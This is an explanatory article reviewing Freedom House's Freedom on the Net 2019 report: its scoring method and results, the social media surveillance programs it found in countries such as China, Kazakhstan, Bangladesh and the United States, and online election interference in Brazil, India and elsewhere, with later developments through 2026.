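# Freedom on the Net 2019: Freedom House's Report on Social Media Surveillance and Election Manipulation

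## What is the report, and how was it made?

*Freedom on the Net* is a yearly assessment of internet freedom by Freedom House, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that does research and advocacy on democracy and human rights. Freedom House scores each country it covers from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free) and publishes a written report on that country's year. The 2019 edition, *The Crisis of Social Media*, came out on 5 November 2019. It covered 65 countries, home to 87 percent of the world's internet users, and its figures are for June 2018 to May 2019, which Freedom House calls the coverage period.

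Freedom House was founded in October 1941, with Wendell Willkie and Eleanor Roosevelt as its first honorary chairs, according to Wikipedia's *Freedom House*. Its flagship publication, *Freedom in the World*, rates political rights and civil liberties. Wikipedia's *Freedom on the Net* dates the internet series to a 2009 pilot on 15 countries. Freedom House skipped 2010 and then expanded the series in stages to 37, 47, 60 and finally 65 countries. The article counts the 2019 report as the ninth in the series, excluding the pilot.

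Two staff members, Adrian Shahbaz and Allie Funk, wrote the overview essay, which presents the main findings. They argued that social media, once a liberating technology, had become "a conduit for surveillance and electoral manipulation". They wrote that governments were buying software to collect and sort people's posts on a scale once possible only for the leading intelligence agencies, and they found advanced programs of this kind in at least 40 of the 65 countries covered. They also found that domestic actors had interfered online in elections in 26 of the 30 countries that held national votes.

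The leading social media platforms are American companies, and Shahbaz and Funk (2019), in *Freedom on the Net 2019*, called their exploitation by antidemocratic forces "in large part a product of American neglect". They suggested that the neglect may have come from naivety about what the internet would do for democracy, or from a hands-off attitude to Silicon Valley. They also gave China and Russia an enormous share of the blame, but they wanted the United States to lead other defenders of an open internet in regulating the platforms fairly.

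Freedom House received some of the money for this report from the US government, which the report criticizes. The summary booklet, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2019* (2019), names five funders: the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor, the New York Community Trust, Google, the Internet Society and Verizon Media. Facebook and Twitter had funded the project in the past. New Atlas (2019), a technology news site, described Freedom House itself as primarily funded by the US government. It is hard to find any sign that the funding softened the text. The US score fell for the third year running, and the booklet faults Google's own YouTube for steering Brazilian viewers toward increasingly radical videos. It would be much harder for outsiders to tell whether funders had influenced which subjects the index measures. In June 2020, *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020),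 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, urged the State Department to stop funding the series unless Freedom House narrowed its focus.

### From draft scores to a rating

According to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2019), it chose countries for the size of their online populations, their regional or global relevance and the distinctive character of their internet policies. Because the sample was not random, a proportion such as 40 of 65 describes only these countries and is not an estimate for the rest of the world. Freedom House also gives some figures as shares of internet users. China, India and the United States together had 39 percent of the world's users, so these percentages can change a lot depending on how Freedom House classed any one of the three.

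Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* describes the procedure used for editions before 2025, when budget cuts forced a change. For each country, staff invited at least one researcher or organization that knew the country and trained them to write a narrative report and propose scores. These authors then attended a ratings review meeting for their region, where participants criticized one another's drafts, compared them with coding guidelines and adjusted the scores. Freedom House staff then edited every country report and reviewed all the scores again, so that the same score would mean roughly the same thing in every country.

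More than 70 analysts worked on the 2019 report, including academics, lawyers, journalists and technology specialists. Some worked for groups that campaign on the rights they were scoring, such as the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union. The analysts for 24 of the 65 countries asked Freedom House to withhold their names. That is an understandable precaution in Egypt or Saudi Arabia, but it means nobody outside the project can look up who proposed those countries' scores or what else the analysts had written. The 24 include China, which ranked last, and the five countries whose scores fell most in 2019 (Sudan, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Bangladesh and Zimbabwe).

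Each author answered 21 questions in three categories. The 2019 country reports use the same question wording and point values as the next year's checklist, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020 Methodology Questions* (2020). The questions are structured as follows.

| Category | Questions | Maximum points | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Obstacles to access | 5 | 25 | Infrastructure, price, shutdowns and state control of networks, choice of provider, independence of regulators |
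| B. Limits on content | 8 | 35 | Blocking, forced deletion, transparency and appeals, self-censorship, manipulation, economic constraints, diversity of sources, online organizing |
| C. Violations of user rights | 8 | 40 | Legal protections, laws against online activity, actual punishments, anonymity and encryption, state surveillance, companies' duty to help monitor users, intimidation and violence, hacking |

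Each question is worth between 3 and 6 points, and more points always mean a freer situation. Each also has a list of unscored sub-questions to guide the analyst on what to consider, though Freedom House accepts that some will not apply everywhere. A country's score is its total across the 21 questions. A score of 70 or more is rated Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and 39 or less Not Free.

Freedom House's 2019 country report *China* illustrates the scoring. China received 8 of 25 points for access: 5 of 6 for infrastructure, 1 of 3 for affordability, 1 of 6 for state control of connectivity, 1 of 6 for the diversity of service providers and 0 of 4 for the independence of regulators. It received 2 of 35 for content and 0 of 40 for user rights, for a total of 10 out of 100. The scores involve considerable judgment. The analysts described access as "relatively affordable for the average citizen"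 but gave only 1 of 3 points for affordability, presumably because the question also covers gaps between regions: 77.8 percent of people in Beijing were online, compared with 39.9 percent in Yunnan province.

The weights are also a judgment. A government that jails people for their posts loses at most 6 points on the question about punishment, and a country with poor cables and unreliable electricity can lose the same 6 on the question about infrastructure. A low total can come from poverty, repression or both, so the three category scores are often more informative than the sum.

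Freedom House reversed its scoring scale in 2019 to match *Freedom in the World*. Through 2018, scores ran from 0 for the best conditions to 100 for the worst, as in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018 Checklist of Questions* (2018). Subtracting an older score from 100 gives its equivalent on the new scale. The ratings still cover equivalent ranges; for example, the Free band of 0 to 30 became 70 to 100.

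### Where surveillance enters the score

Surveillance is half of the 2019 edition's theme but accounts for only a small part of the scores. One question in the third category, worth up to 6 of the 100 points, covers it directly: "Does state surveillance of internet activities infringe on users' right to privacy?" A neighboring question, also worth up to 6, covers what companies must do to help the government monitor their users. Surveillance can also lower a country's score indirectly, through the 4-point question on self-censorship, if people hold back online because they think the state is watching.

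The 6-point question on surveillance covers more than social media monitoring. In the 2020 checklist, it also covers bulk collection of communications, legal oversight, the interception of private messages, spyware (software that breaks into a particular person's device) and local police practices, and it has a sub-question on the use of artificial intelligence for surveillance without appropriate oversight. Freedom House's *United States*, the country report for 2019, gives the country 2 of 6 and discusses agencies that monitor social media, warrantless searches of travelers' phones, the National Security Agency's collection programs and the police use of devices that imitate mobile phone towers. There is no way to tell how many of the four lost points were for social media monitoring. Full marks for surveillance would have raised the United States' overall score from 77 to 81, which is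 in the same Free band.

Freedom House produced the count of 40 countries with advanced monitoring programs separately from the scores, by sorting countries according to whether they had such a program. A country could therefore enter the count while its score stayed the same, and a large program adds as much to the count as a small one. The same is true of the count of 26 countries with election interference. Freedom House published the scores in one data file, what it calls key internet controls (such as blocking, shutdowns and arrests) in a second, and the findings on social media surveillance and election interference in a third. The care taken with the 21 questions, including regional meetings and second readings, is a reason to trust the scores, but not automatically a reason to trust the thematic counts.

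### The results for 2019

Shahbaz and Funk reported that global internet freedom had declined for the ninth consecutive year, meaning that "declines outnumber gains" among the countries assessed. Scores fell in 33 countries, rose in 16 and did not change in the remaining 16, according to the key findings reproduced in InfoDocket's *Freedom House Publishes Freedom on the Net 2019 Report* (2019). Each country counts once, regardless of its population or the size of the change. Since the 2019 edition was the ninth after the pilot, Freedom House had by then reported a decline in every full edition.

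| Country | Change in points | 2019 score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | +11 | 28 | Not Free |
| Angola | +4 | 64 | Partly Free |
| Armenia | +3 | 76 | Free |
| Brazil | −5 | 64 | Partly Free |
| Kazakhstan | −6 | 32 | Not Free |
| Sudan | −10 | 25 | Not Free |

None of these six countries changed its rating. Ethiopia gained the most, after a new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, unblocked 260 websites and lifted a state of emergency, but it remained well inside Not Free. Sudan fell the most. The authorities there blocked social media several times, once for two months, during the protests that ended Omar al-Bashir's three decades in power.

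The reasons for the falls fit the report's thesis only in part. Brazil's score fell mainly because supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread rumors and doctored images over YouTube and WhatsApp during the 2018 presidential campaign, which is the kind of abuse Shahbaz and Funk had in mind. The other four large falls came mostly from older methods. Sudan, Kazakhstan, Bangladesh and Zimbabwe blocked platforms or websites or cut connections. Bangladesh also arrested journalists and ordinary users, and Zimbabwe's worsening economy made the internet less affordable. On the whole, these governments were shutting people out of social media rather than exploiting it, though a push for real-time electronic surveillance contributed to Kazakhstan's decline. The scores are even weaker evidence for the claim about American neglect, because none of the 21 questions covers why the platforms were open to abuse.

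Iceland ranked first with 95 points, followed by Estonia with 94 and Canada with 87. Iceland brought no civil or criminal cases against users for what they wrote online during the coverage period. China came last with 10, below Iran with 15 and Syria with 17. According to the booklet and the China report, this was China's fourth year in a row in last place. Radio Free Asia's *China Named Worst Abuser of Internet Freedom in Freedom House Report* (2019) repeated that figure, but the web version of the overview has "fifth", which looks like an error. Freedom House rated 15 countries Free, 29 Partly Free and 21 Not Free. The Not Free countries had 35 percent of the world's internet users, and more than half of those users were in China.

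Freedom House also found that 47 of the 65 countries had arrested people for political, social or religious speech online, the highest number it had recorded. This figure comes from the table of key internet controls, which includes a country if it had even one new arrest, imprisonment or prolonged detention during the coverage period. A country that detained one blogger therefore counts the same as China, where courts gave people who ran human rights websites sentences of up to 12 years. The related estimate that 71 percent of internet users lived in countries with such arrests does not measure any individual's risk.

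Freedom on the Net 2019 links the arrests to surveillance by predicting that blanket monitoring of social media would "undoubtedly lead to more arrests". That is plausible, and the analysts for China said that better surveillance technology and wider police access to user data had helped drive a rise in arrests and prosecutions there. For the other 46 countries, the table doesn't show how the police found the people they detained. An arrest that began with an informer, a complaint from an offended official or a screenshot from a private chat would be recorded in the same way as one that began with an automated search.

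## What did it find about governments monitoring social media?

Freedom House found that at least 40 of the 65 countries had advanced programs for monitoring social media, and that 15 of them had started or expanded their programs within the past year. In Asia, 13 of 15 countries had such programs in use or under development. In the report's chapter *Social Media Surveillance*, Shahbaz and Funk (2019) argued that a growing commercial market had made mass monitoring available to smaller and poorer states and to local police in democracies. Freedom House also wrote in its summary booklet that nearly 3 billion people "are being monitored", a figure that appears to count every internet user in the 40 countries.

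### How the tools work

Shahbaz and Funk define social media surveillance as collecting and processing personal data from digital communication platforms, often with automated tools that analyze it in real time. The software gathers posts, profiles and contact lists to analyze, either by copying public pages or through the interfaces that platforms provide for other companies' software.

Link analysis software maps people as points and their messages, contacts or shared activities as lines between them, so police can start with one person and trace connections outward. According to Human Rights Watch's *Police 'Big Data' Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017), police in the Chinese city of Jinan wanted a system to find anyone who had "travelled together twice" with a person of concern. People can attract attention this way without writing anything suspicious. Shahbaz and Funk describe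 a Uighur man whom the authorities in Xinjiang reportedly detained and interrogated for three days because one of his WeChat contacts had "checked in" from Mecca.

Sentiment analysis assigns an attitude, such as hostile or supportive, to a piece of text. Developers typically train the software on posts that people have labeled. It then scores new posts based on which words and phrases tend to go with each label. In May 2019 Russian authorities invited bids for technology to analyze the sentiment of posts about Vladimir Putin.

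Other software infers where people have been, where they are and where they will probably go next. It uses location tags and check-ins, and can also use the places a person mentions or photographs. Machine learning can combine all these kinds of data and find patterns that a human analyst would miss, including patterns nobody specified in advance.

Governments had been monitoring social media by hand for years. The Iranian authorities claimed to have 42,000 volunteers watching online speech, and the Chinese Communist Party had recruited thousands of people to report problematic posts. Human monitors can recognize a joke and use false accounts to get into private groups. But a volunteer who reads one post at a time is unlikely to notice that 30 strangers all follow the same exiled politician. Software can compare millions of accounts at once, and adding more costs relatively little.

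Spyware collects much more information than social media surveillance, but about far fewer people. Remote Control System, made by the Italian company HackingTeam, gave its operator access to a device's files, microphones, cameras, messages and passwords, according to IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026). The operator has to infect each device separately. Social media surveillance mostly uses material that people have already shared, so it requires no hacking and often no warrant. Law enforcement agencies generally don't have to meet the legal standards for wiretaps when the information is public, according to Freedom House's *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance*.

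### What governments paid

Shahbaz and Funk relied largely on prices to support their argument about the market. The table gives their figures and one from Human Rights Watch for Tianjin.

| Buyer or seller | Amount | Product | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semptian, a Chinese company | $1.5–2.5 million | Monitoring the internet activity of 5 million people | An employee's email to an undercover reporter |
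| Tianjin police, China | About $4 million | A system combining many kinds of personal data | Police tender |
| Kazakhstan | $4.3 million | Detecting political discontent on social media | Hacked documents |
| Nigeria | $6.6 million | A "Social Media Mining Suite" | The 2018 government budget |
| Bangladesh | $14 million | Monitoring rumors and propaganda in real time | Government allocation |
| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | $42.3 million | One year of FALCON, a database tool from the American company Palantir | Contract payment |

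Semptian's price comes to between 30 and 50 cents a person, which Shahbaz and Funk called "an affordable price for most dictators". But this figure is a salesman's quote, which doesn't show that anyone bought anything at that price. A budget line at least shows that a government intended to buy something.

The Semptian figure comes from The Intercept (2019), an American news site. One of its reporters posed as a customer, and a Semptian employee, Zhu Wenying, emailed the reporter the price for a system named Aegis. Zhu said that including phone calls, text messages and locations would cost another $2 million to $5 million, which would bring the total to between 70 cents and $1.50 a person.

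Aegis also collects more than social media activity. It is installed in phone and internet networks, where it gathers emails, calls, text messages, locations and browsing histories. Two people familiar with Semptian's work told The Intercept that the equipment was in China's networks, and The Intercept obtained a 16-minute demonstration video in which Aegis tracks someone's movements around Shenzhen. The evidence that Aegis exists and that China uses it is therefore fairly good.

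The evidence for its scale is weaker. Zhu wrote that Aegis covered more than 200 million people in China. According to a second article from The Intercept (2019), Zhu said that Semptian had "covered the whole country" somewhere abroad, but would not name the country. Joss Wright of the Oxford Internet Institute thought a system of that size was technically feasible but that Semptian might have inflated its figures. Shahbaz and Funk correctly attributed the 200 million figure to the company. They were less careful with the price, presenting one employee's quote as the company's range.

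### Kazakhstan and Bangladesh

The Kazakh purchase is less certain than it looks in the report. *Report says hackers detected online protest-sniffing software in Kazakhstan* (Kumenov, 2018) describes documents that the hacking group Digital Revolution published in December 2018. The group said they came from the servers of Kvant, a Moscow research institute under Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). According to the documents, Kvant used neural networks to search Facebook, Instagram and two Russian platforms for phrases that might signal discontent. One document described a similar system for Kazakhstan, with a Kazakh company, also called Kvant, as the contractor and the Moscow institute as its subcontractor.

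Kazakhstan's information ministry had publicly set aside about $5 million for an automated monitoring system, which it said would curb incitement to terrorism, extremism and suicide. The owner of the Kazakh Kvant confirmed that her company was working on a monitoring system but denied any contact with the Russian institute. BBC Russian looked for government records of the purchase and found none. The $4.3 million figure also comes from the hacked documents, according to Civicus Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms worldwide.

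So it is well established that Kazakhstan wanted such a system, budgeted for it and had a local company working on it. The claims that the sale took place and that the supplier was Russian come from the hacked documents. IStories, a Russian investigative outlet, was still treating the breach of Kvant as genuine in July 2026, which makes the documents more credible but doesn't confirm that Kazakhstan received anything. Shahbaz and Funk wrote that the purchase "was reported", but they stated the supplier's links to the FSB as fact and left out the contractor's denial.

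The purchase is easier to document in Bangladesh. The Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit that human rights groups accuse of hundreds of extrajudicial killings, published an *Invitation for Tender* in December 2018 for a license for "Location Based Social Network Monitoring System Software". Privacy International's *Amid Crackdown in Bangladesh, Government Forces Continue Spytech Shopping Spree* found that two of the unit's officers had approval to travel to the United States in April 2019 for training on software of the same name.

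Shahbaz and Funk gave this as an example of Asian countries working "in close cooperation with US authorities". Privacy International's entry doesn't support that, because it records permission for two officers to travel but doesn't identify who would train them. Several other trips on the list involved private suppliers. On one of them, the training was in California and was organized by Yaana Technologies, which provides interception systems. Since the battalion had just invited bids for the software, a vendor seems more likely than the US government to have hosted the officers. The report's other example fits the claim much better. In September 2018, US Army personnel in North Carolina trained Philippine officials who were setting up a social media monitoring unit.

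Privacy International cites local reports from June 2018 that another Bangladeshi agency besides the battalion, the National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre, wanted a social media monitoring system costing nearly 25 million euros. In October 2018 the government allocated $14 million to a new program for identifying "fake news" and propaganda, according to Freedom House's country report on Bangladesh.

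### China and Vietnam

China's "Police Cloud" is the most ambitious system in the chapter, and social media supplies only part of its data. Human Rights Watch studied 2015–2017 police tender documents from Tianjin and two provinces. In the city of Weihai, police planned to combine 63 types of their own data with 115 types from 43 other government departments and industries. The data included medical records, the names of people who had petitioned the government, parcel deliveries, and usernames on WeChat and Weibo. Tianjin's police wanted to be able to monitor "people who have extreme thoughts" and Uighurs from southern Xinjiang.

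Tender documents describe what police hoped to buy, so they are weak evidence of what the systems could do. Human Rights Watch also reported serious obstacles: other agencies resisted sharing data, the records were inconsistent, and few officers knew how to analyze them. But there is some evidence that police used such systems. A Chinese newspaper described one in Shandong that sent alerts to officers' phones. In September 2015 it alerted police that a man with a drug record had checked into a hotel. Officers visited him, discovered that his sister had once been punished for "endangering state security", and placed him under special monitoring.

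In October 2018, Vietnam announced a national surveillance unit with technology to analyze, evaluate and categorize millions of posts. Shahbaz and Funk also describe the case of Lê Đình Lượng, an activist whom a court had sentenced several weeks earlier to 20 years in prison, partly for Facebook posts. His case shows how Vietnam punished critics, and so why better monitoring would be dangerous, but it doesn't show any effect of the new technology.

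### Monitoring in democracies

Shahbaz and Funk argued that democratic governments had first used social media surveillance tools against terrorism and other serious crime and were now turning them on protesters and travelers. In their clearest example of automated analysis, London police reportedly monitored nearly 9,000 activists, many with no criminal background, using location tracking and sentiment analysis on data from Facebook, Twitter and other platforms. They then compiled a secret file on each person.

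In the United States, leaked documents revealed in March 2019 that Customs and Border Protection had listed 59 activists, journalists, lawyers and Facebook group administrators for extra scrutiny at the Mexican border. Nine of them were later arrested. The list is good evidence of political targeting, but officials could have made it without advanced software. In New York City, ICE used social media to track groups that opposed the administration's immigration and gun policies.

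Searches of travelers' phones and computers at the US border rose from 8,503 in fiscal year 2015 to 33,295 in fiscal year 2018, an increase of 292 percent, while inbound travel grew by less than 3 percent. Officers have the device in hand during these searches, so they can see private material that remote monitoring would miss. Shahbaz and Funk connected the searches to social media surveillance because the information often ends up in large government databases. Agents using ICE's FALCON, for example, could look for links between people in data from border searches, private data brokers and other intelligence collection.

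US monitoring of noncitizens has expanded considerably since the report. In March 2025 State Department officials revealed a program called "Catch and Revoke", which would use artificial intelligence to scan social media accounts for foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke their visas. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute cited in Freedom House's article on the program, estimated that the administration planned to collect the social media identifiers of more than 33 million people, including applicants for permanent residence.

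During the same period, federal authorities revoked the visas of some foreigners over nonviolent posts and detained them for one to two months, according to Freedom House's 2025 country report. They released three of them after courts ruled that the detentions had probably violated the First Amendment. It's not clear that automated monitoring led to these cases. Federal agencies also investigated people whose names they found on a private website that accuses individuals of hating the United States, Israel and Jews. International students won another ruling over pro-Palestinian speech in the summer of 2026, according to Civicus Monitor's *International students win ruling over pro-Palestine speech*.

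US citizens have also been targets. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the overview essay of the 2026 edition, reports that federal law enforcement carried out "extensive surveillance" of online activists who mobilized against the presence of ICE agents in Minnesota. The government also prosecuted online journalists who had reported on the protests.

The United States scored 77 in 2019 and 73 in 2026. It is still rated Free, but Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, noted that it was only four points away from Partly Free. Three of the four lost points came in the 2025 edition, when Freedom House took one point each for political pressure on regulators, a chilling effect on digital activism and the detention of foreigners over their posts. The score on the state surveillance question stayed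 at 2 of 6 in that edition. The expansion of monitoring thus affected the total mainly through its consequences, and a reader who looked only at the surveillance question would see little change since 2019.

### How often the software is wrong

Shahbaz and Funk warned that software easily misreads posts, likes and shares, especially slang and languages other than English. They cited research that found language-processing tools to be 70 to 80 percent accurate. They also found little if any public evidence that social media surveillance worked better than less invasive ways of protecting national security and fighting serious crime.

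A tool that is 80 percent accurate produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that police run one million posts through a tool, that 1,000 of them contain real threats, and that the tool is right 80 percent of the time about both threats and harmless posts. It flags 800 threats and misses 200. It also flags 20 percent of the 999,000 harmless posts, or 199,800. About one flagged post in 250 is a real threat, so officers would have to read about 200,000 posts to find the 800.

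The same tool would be correct more often for a government looking for its critics, because criticism is much more common than threats. If 100,000 of the million posts were critical, the tool would flag 80,000 of them and 180,000 others, so nearly a third of the flags would be correct. Such a government may also care less about mistakes, since questioning an innocent person can still frighten others into silence.

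Part of the 2019 warning is weaker now because current language models handle slang, less common languages and the context of a conversation much better than older tools did. An official can also search for a new kind of opinion by describing it in a sentence, whereas developers once had to collect thousands of labeled examples. But when threats are rare, even a much more accurate tool makes many errors. At 99 percent accuracy, the tool in the example would flag 990 threats and 9,990 harmless posts, so about ten of every eleven flags would still be wrong.

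Officials still have to define a category such as "pro-Hamas", however good the software is. Their definition determines whether a post against the war in Gaza counts as support for Hamas, and a very accurate model could apply a bad definition to millions of people. In 2025 Freedom House was still warning that automated tools could misinterpret speech or context and get the wrong person arrested.

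### What became of the recommendations

In its 2019 report, Freedom House mainly recommended strict oversight. It wanted governments to be open about their monitoring programs, independent bodies to audit the tools and publish the results, and people harmed by the tools to have a remedy. This has largely not happened in the United States. Congress "did not adequately reform disproportionate surveillance practices", according to Freedom House's 2024 country report. Freedom House was still calling for accountability mechanisms to discourage the misuse of surveillance tools in the 2026 edition, according to Hendrix and Jahangir.

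The booklet also urged governments not to monitor peaceful protests or nonviolent political groups through social media, and not to collect social media data in bulk for immigration and visa decisions. The US government has since gone against both recommendations by surveilling activists in Minnesota and planning to gather identifiers from 33 million people.

Freedom House asked Congress for a federal privacy law that would let people see, delete and transfer their data and would require judicial authorization before the government could obtain it. The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in 2024, although states were increasingly pursuing their own. Such a law might also limit monitoring that relies on private data brokers, from which government agencies buy some of their information.

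Freedom on the Net 2019 recommended that the United States restrict sales of monitoring tools, including those using machine learning, to any country that Freedom House rated Partly Free or Not Free. It also recommended that democracies restrict training in how to use them. The case of the Chinese company Semptian shows that export controls would be hard to apply. The Intercept reported that Semptian had improved its surveillance equipment by working with IBM and the American chipmaker Xilinx, under a foundation that Google and IBM had set up. IBM denied having worked with Semptian on joint technology development, and the foundation said its technology was "general purpose" and did not require an export license. American controls on finished monitoring software would not have stopped Semptian from selling its own.

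In December 2021 the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on one of the buyers in the report, Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, and on six of its current and former officers, according to Organiser (2021), an Indian magazine. The Treasury cited allegations of serious human rights abuses in Bangladesh's war on drugs.

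## What did it find about elections?

Freedom House found that domestic actors interfered online in 26 of the 30 countries that held national elections or referendums during the coverage period. *Digital Election Interference* (Shahbaz and Funk, 2019) divides the methods into informational, technical and legal measures. Freedom House counted a country if domestic actors used at least one of them.

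| Measure | Countries | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 24 | Coordinated use of partisan commentators, bots (automated accounts), group administrators or news sites to spread false or misleading content |
| Technical | At least 14 | Cutting connections, blocking platforms or websites, and cyberattacks by suspected domestic actors |
| Legal | 12 | Arrests for political expression online, and new laws that criminalize online speech |

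These counts overlap, adding up to 50 across 26 countries, or an average of about two kinds of interference per country. India had all three: parties spread misleading content, some citizens lost their internet connections around the vote, and police detained a journalist for criticizing Prime Minister Narendra Modi on Facebook.

The count of 26 countries covers informational measures by parties and private groups as well as governments, so it doesn't mean that 26 governments interfered. The United States is included because false and hyperpartisan content spread widely before its 2018 midterm elections, and Egypt because thousands of websites were blocked during a referendum. Six of the 26 countries were rated Free for internet freedom: Australia, Georgia, Hungary, Italy, South Africa and the United States. The count excludes foreign operations, such as a cyberattack on Australia's Parliament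 attributed to China.

Freedom House also reported that political leaders had employed people to covertly shape online opinion in 38 of the 65 countries it assessed, the most it had recorded. This figure covers the whole year and includes countries that held no vote. *The Global Disinformation Order* (2019), by Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute, found organized social media manipulation by governments or parties in 70 countries. Bradshaw and Howard didn't limit their study to a fixed list of countries, so their higher count doesn't contradict Freedom House's.

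### Brazil's WhatsApp groups

Shahbaz and Funk wrote that operatives in Brazil's 2018 election used software to copy phone numbers from Facebook and add their owners to coordinated WhatsApp groups. The operatives could select people by location, gender or income. Some groups averaged more than 1,000 posts a day, and their administrators sent misleading memes about Jair Bolsonaro's main opponent, Fernando Haddad of the left-wing Workers' Party.

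BBC News' *How WhatsApp is being abused in Brazil's elections* supports the account of the software. Campaigners could search Facebook by keyword, page or public group and collect almost 1,000 phone numbers in under ten minutes. A student in Campinas told the BBC he had been added to three groups where four people dominated the conversation, sending dozens of memes and videos against the Workers' Party every day.

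But BBC News also found that campaigns for various parties and candidates had used bulk messaging. Shahbaz and Funk left this out and described the software in a passage about Bolsonaro and his movement, which makes it look as if only his side used it.

The claim about money came from the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. According to the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco, Folha reported that companies were buying bulk messages against the Workers' Party in contracts worth up to 12 million reais each. Brazilian law prohibits companies from donating to campaigns. Folha named the retailer Havan as one of the buyers, which Havan's owner denied. Bolsonaro also denied the accusations and called the messages "voluntary support". Freedom House acknowledged in its country report that there was no hard evidence of his involvement. Shahbaz and Funk wrote that businesses "reportedly" funded the campaign,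 but they didn't include the denials.

In October 2021 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court unanimously dismissed two cases against Bolsonaro and his running mate over the messaging because the plaintiffs had not proved that the alleged conduct was serious enough, according to the court's bulletin, TSE. Two judges considered the scheme proven, while two others saw no adequate evidence of it, according to O Popular's *TSE forma maioria contra cassação de Bolsonaro*. The dismissal therefore doesn't show that Folha's story was false.

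A majority of the court also ruled that mass messaging of disinformation could in future count as an abuse of economic power. Justice Alexandre de Moraes warned that people who spread fake news in the 2022 election could go to prison and that candidates involved in it could be banned from running, according to Reuters' *Electoral court clears Bolsonaro, judge warns of fake news crackdown* (2021).

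On the same day, the court removed a state legislator from office and barred him from running for eight years. He had broadcast false claims of voting machine fraud on election day in 2018. Shahbaz and Funk had argued that the risk of punishment for such conduct was generally small compared with the gains of winning. The penalty was severe but came three years after the vote.

WhatsApp said it had banned accounts linked to bulk messaging companies and was taking legal action against them. Researchers wanted it to reduce the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five, the limit already in place in India. WhatsApp replied that there wasn't enough time before the runoff, but it introduced the limit worldwide in January 2019.

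### India's party volunteers

Shahbaz and Funk wrote that India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the opposition Indian National Congress had "respectively deployed 1.2 million and 800,000 die-hard supporters" to create and spread disinformation. Both numbers are weakly supported. In its country report on India, Freedom House attributes them to Amit Malviya, the head of the BJP's information technology unit. Malviya was estimating how many volunteers each party had, not how many of them spread falsehoods. For Congress, he was also estimating the size of a rival party's operation.

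Other counts of party volunteers vary widely. The Conversation's *India's WhatsApp election* reports that more than 900,000 BJP volunteers were setting up neighborhood WhatsApp groups. Oman Observer's *‘Cyber warriors’ sway Indian election* describes only "tens of thousands" of volunteers for the BJP and Congress, though Congress's social media chief said the party had 300,000 WhatsApp groups and could reach up to 20 million people a day.

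The evidence about what the parties shared is better. The Oxford study *News and Information over Facebook and WhatsApp during the Indian Election Campaign* (2019) collected content for two months before the vote. It classified more than a quarter of what the BJP shared, and a fifth of what Congress shared, as "junk news", a category for sensational, extremist or conspiratorial material. An alliance of two regional parties shared very little of it.

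Researchers and platforms also found covert coordination on both sides. Fifty accounts produced about two-thirds of the first 49,000 tweets behind a hashtag welcoming Modi to Tamil Nadu, and bots also promoted the opposing hashtag. In April 2019 Facebook removed hundreds of pages, accounts and groups that were linked to the BJP or Congress and had more than 2.5 million followers in total. *Trend Alert* (2021) documents how an organization working across several platforms manipulated Twitter trends during the election.

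The volunteer networks continued after 2019. Before the 2024 election, ten BJP social media coordinators in Uttar Pradesh said they ran hundreds of WhatsApp groups with between 200 and 2,000 members each, according to BBC News' *Lok Sabha 2024*.

### Blocking, shutdowns and arrests

In April 2019 Egypt held a referendum on constitutional amendments that would let President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi stay in office through 2030. Opponents started an online petition called Batel, meaning "void", and collected 60,000 signatures on the first day. Censors then blocked the site. The campaigners put copies at other addresses, and censors blocked those too, along with at least 34,000 other websites. Unrelated sites often share a server address, so blocking one address can make many sites unreachable.

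Bangladesh used broader restrictions before its December 2018 election. The authorities first blocked Skype, which exiled opposition leaders were using to talk to activists at home. They then repeatedly restricted mobile internet across the country before and on election day, so people couldn't use any messaging or social media app on their phones. A few months earlier, the government had passed the Digital Security Act, which set prison sentences for some kinds of online "propaganda". Police later arrested the editor of a news site under it.

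Defaming public officials was one of the most common charges in the 12 countries with legal measures. Malawi arrested two activists in the months before its May 2019 election for posts the authorities considered insulting to the president and first lady. Turkish police arrested several people for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan before the June 2018 elections. It's hard to tell how much the elections contributed to these arrests, because Shahbaz and Funk don't compare them with arrests at other times, and Turkey also prosecutes people for insulting the president when no vote is approaching.

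Thailand's election commission wrote rules specifically for the campaign that were vague about what candidates could post and made violations a crime. One opposition candidate deactivated her Facebook account to avoid breaking the rules.

### Why Partly Free countries fared worst

Internet freedom scores were most likely to fall around elections in countries that Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* rated Partly Free. Shahbaz and Funk suggested that elections in these countries are still somewhat competitive, so incumbents with authoritarian ambitions need more censorship and manipulation to stay in power. Critical websites are less of a threat to dictators who control the vote count, and leaders of strong democracies have less power to block such sites.

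This explanation fits website blocking and arrests, which are mainly government powers, better than it fits disinformation. It doesn't explain Brazil, where Bolsonaro was a challenger. It doesn't easily explain Cambodia either, where the authorities had already banned the main opposition party in 2017 but still ordered service providers to block more than a dozen independent news outlets around the July 2018 vote.

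Freedom House also wrote in its summary booklet that internet users in Partly Free countries were the most likely to experience election interference, making up 1 billion of the 1.6 billion users affected. But this figure uses the internet freedom ratings, which rated India Partly Free, while *Freedom in the World* rated it Free at the time. India's 466 million users account for nearly half of the billion, so the figure adds little support to the argument about competitive elections.

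### Did manipulation change votes?

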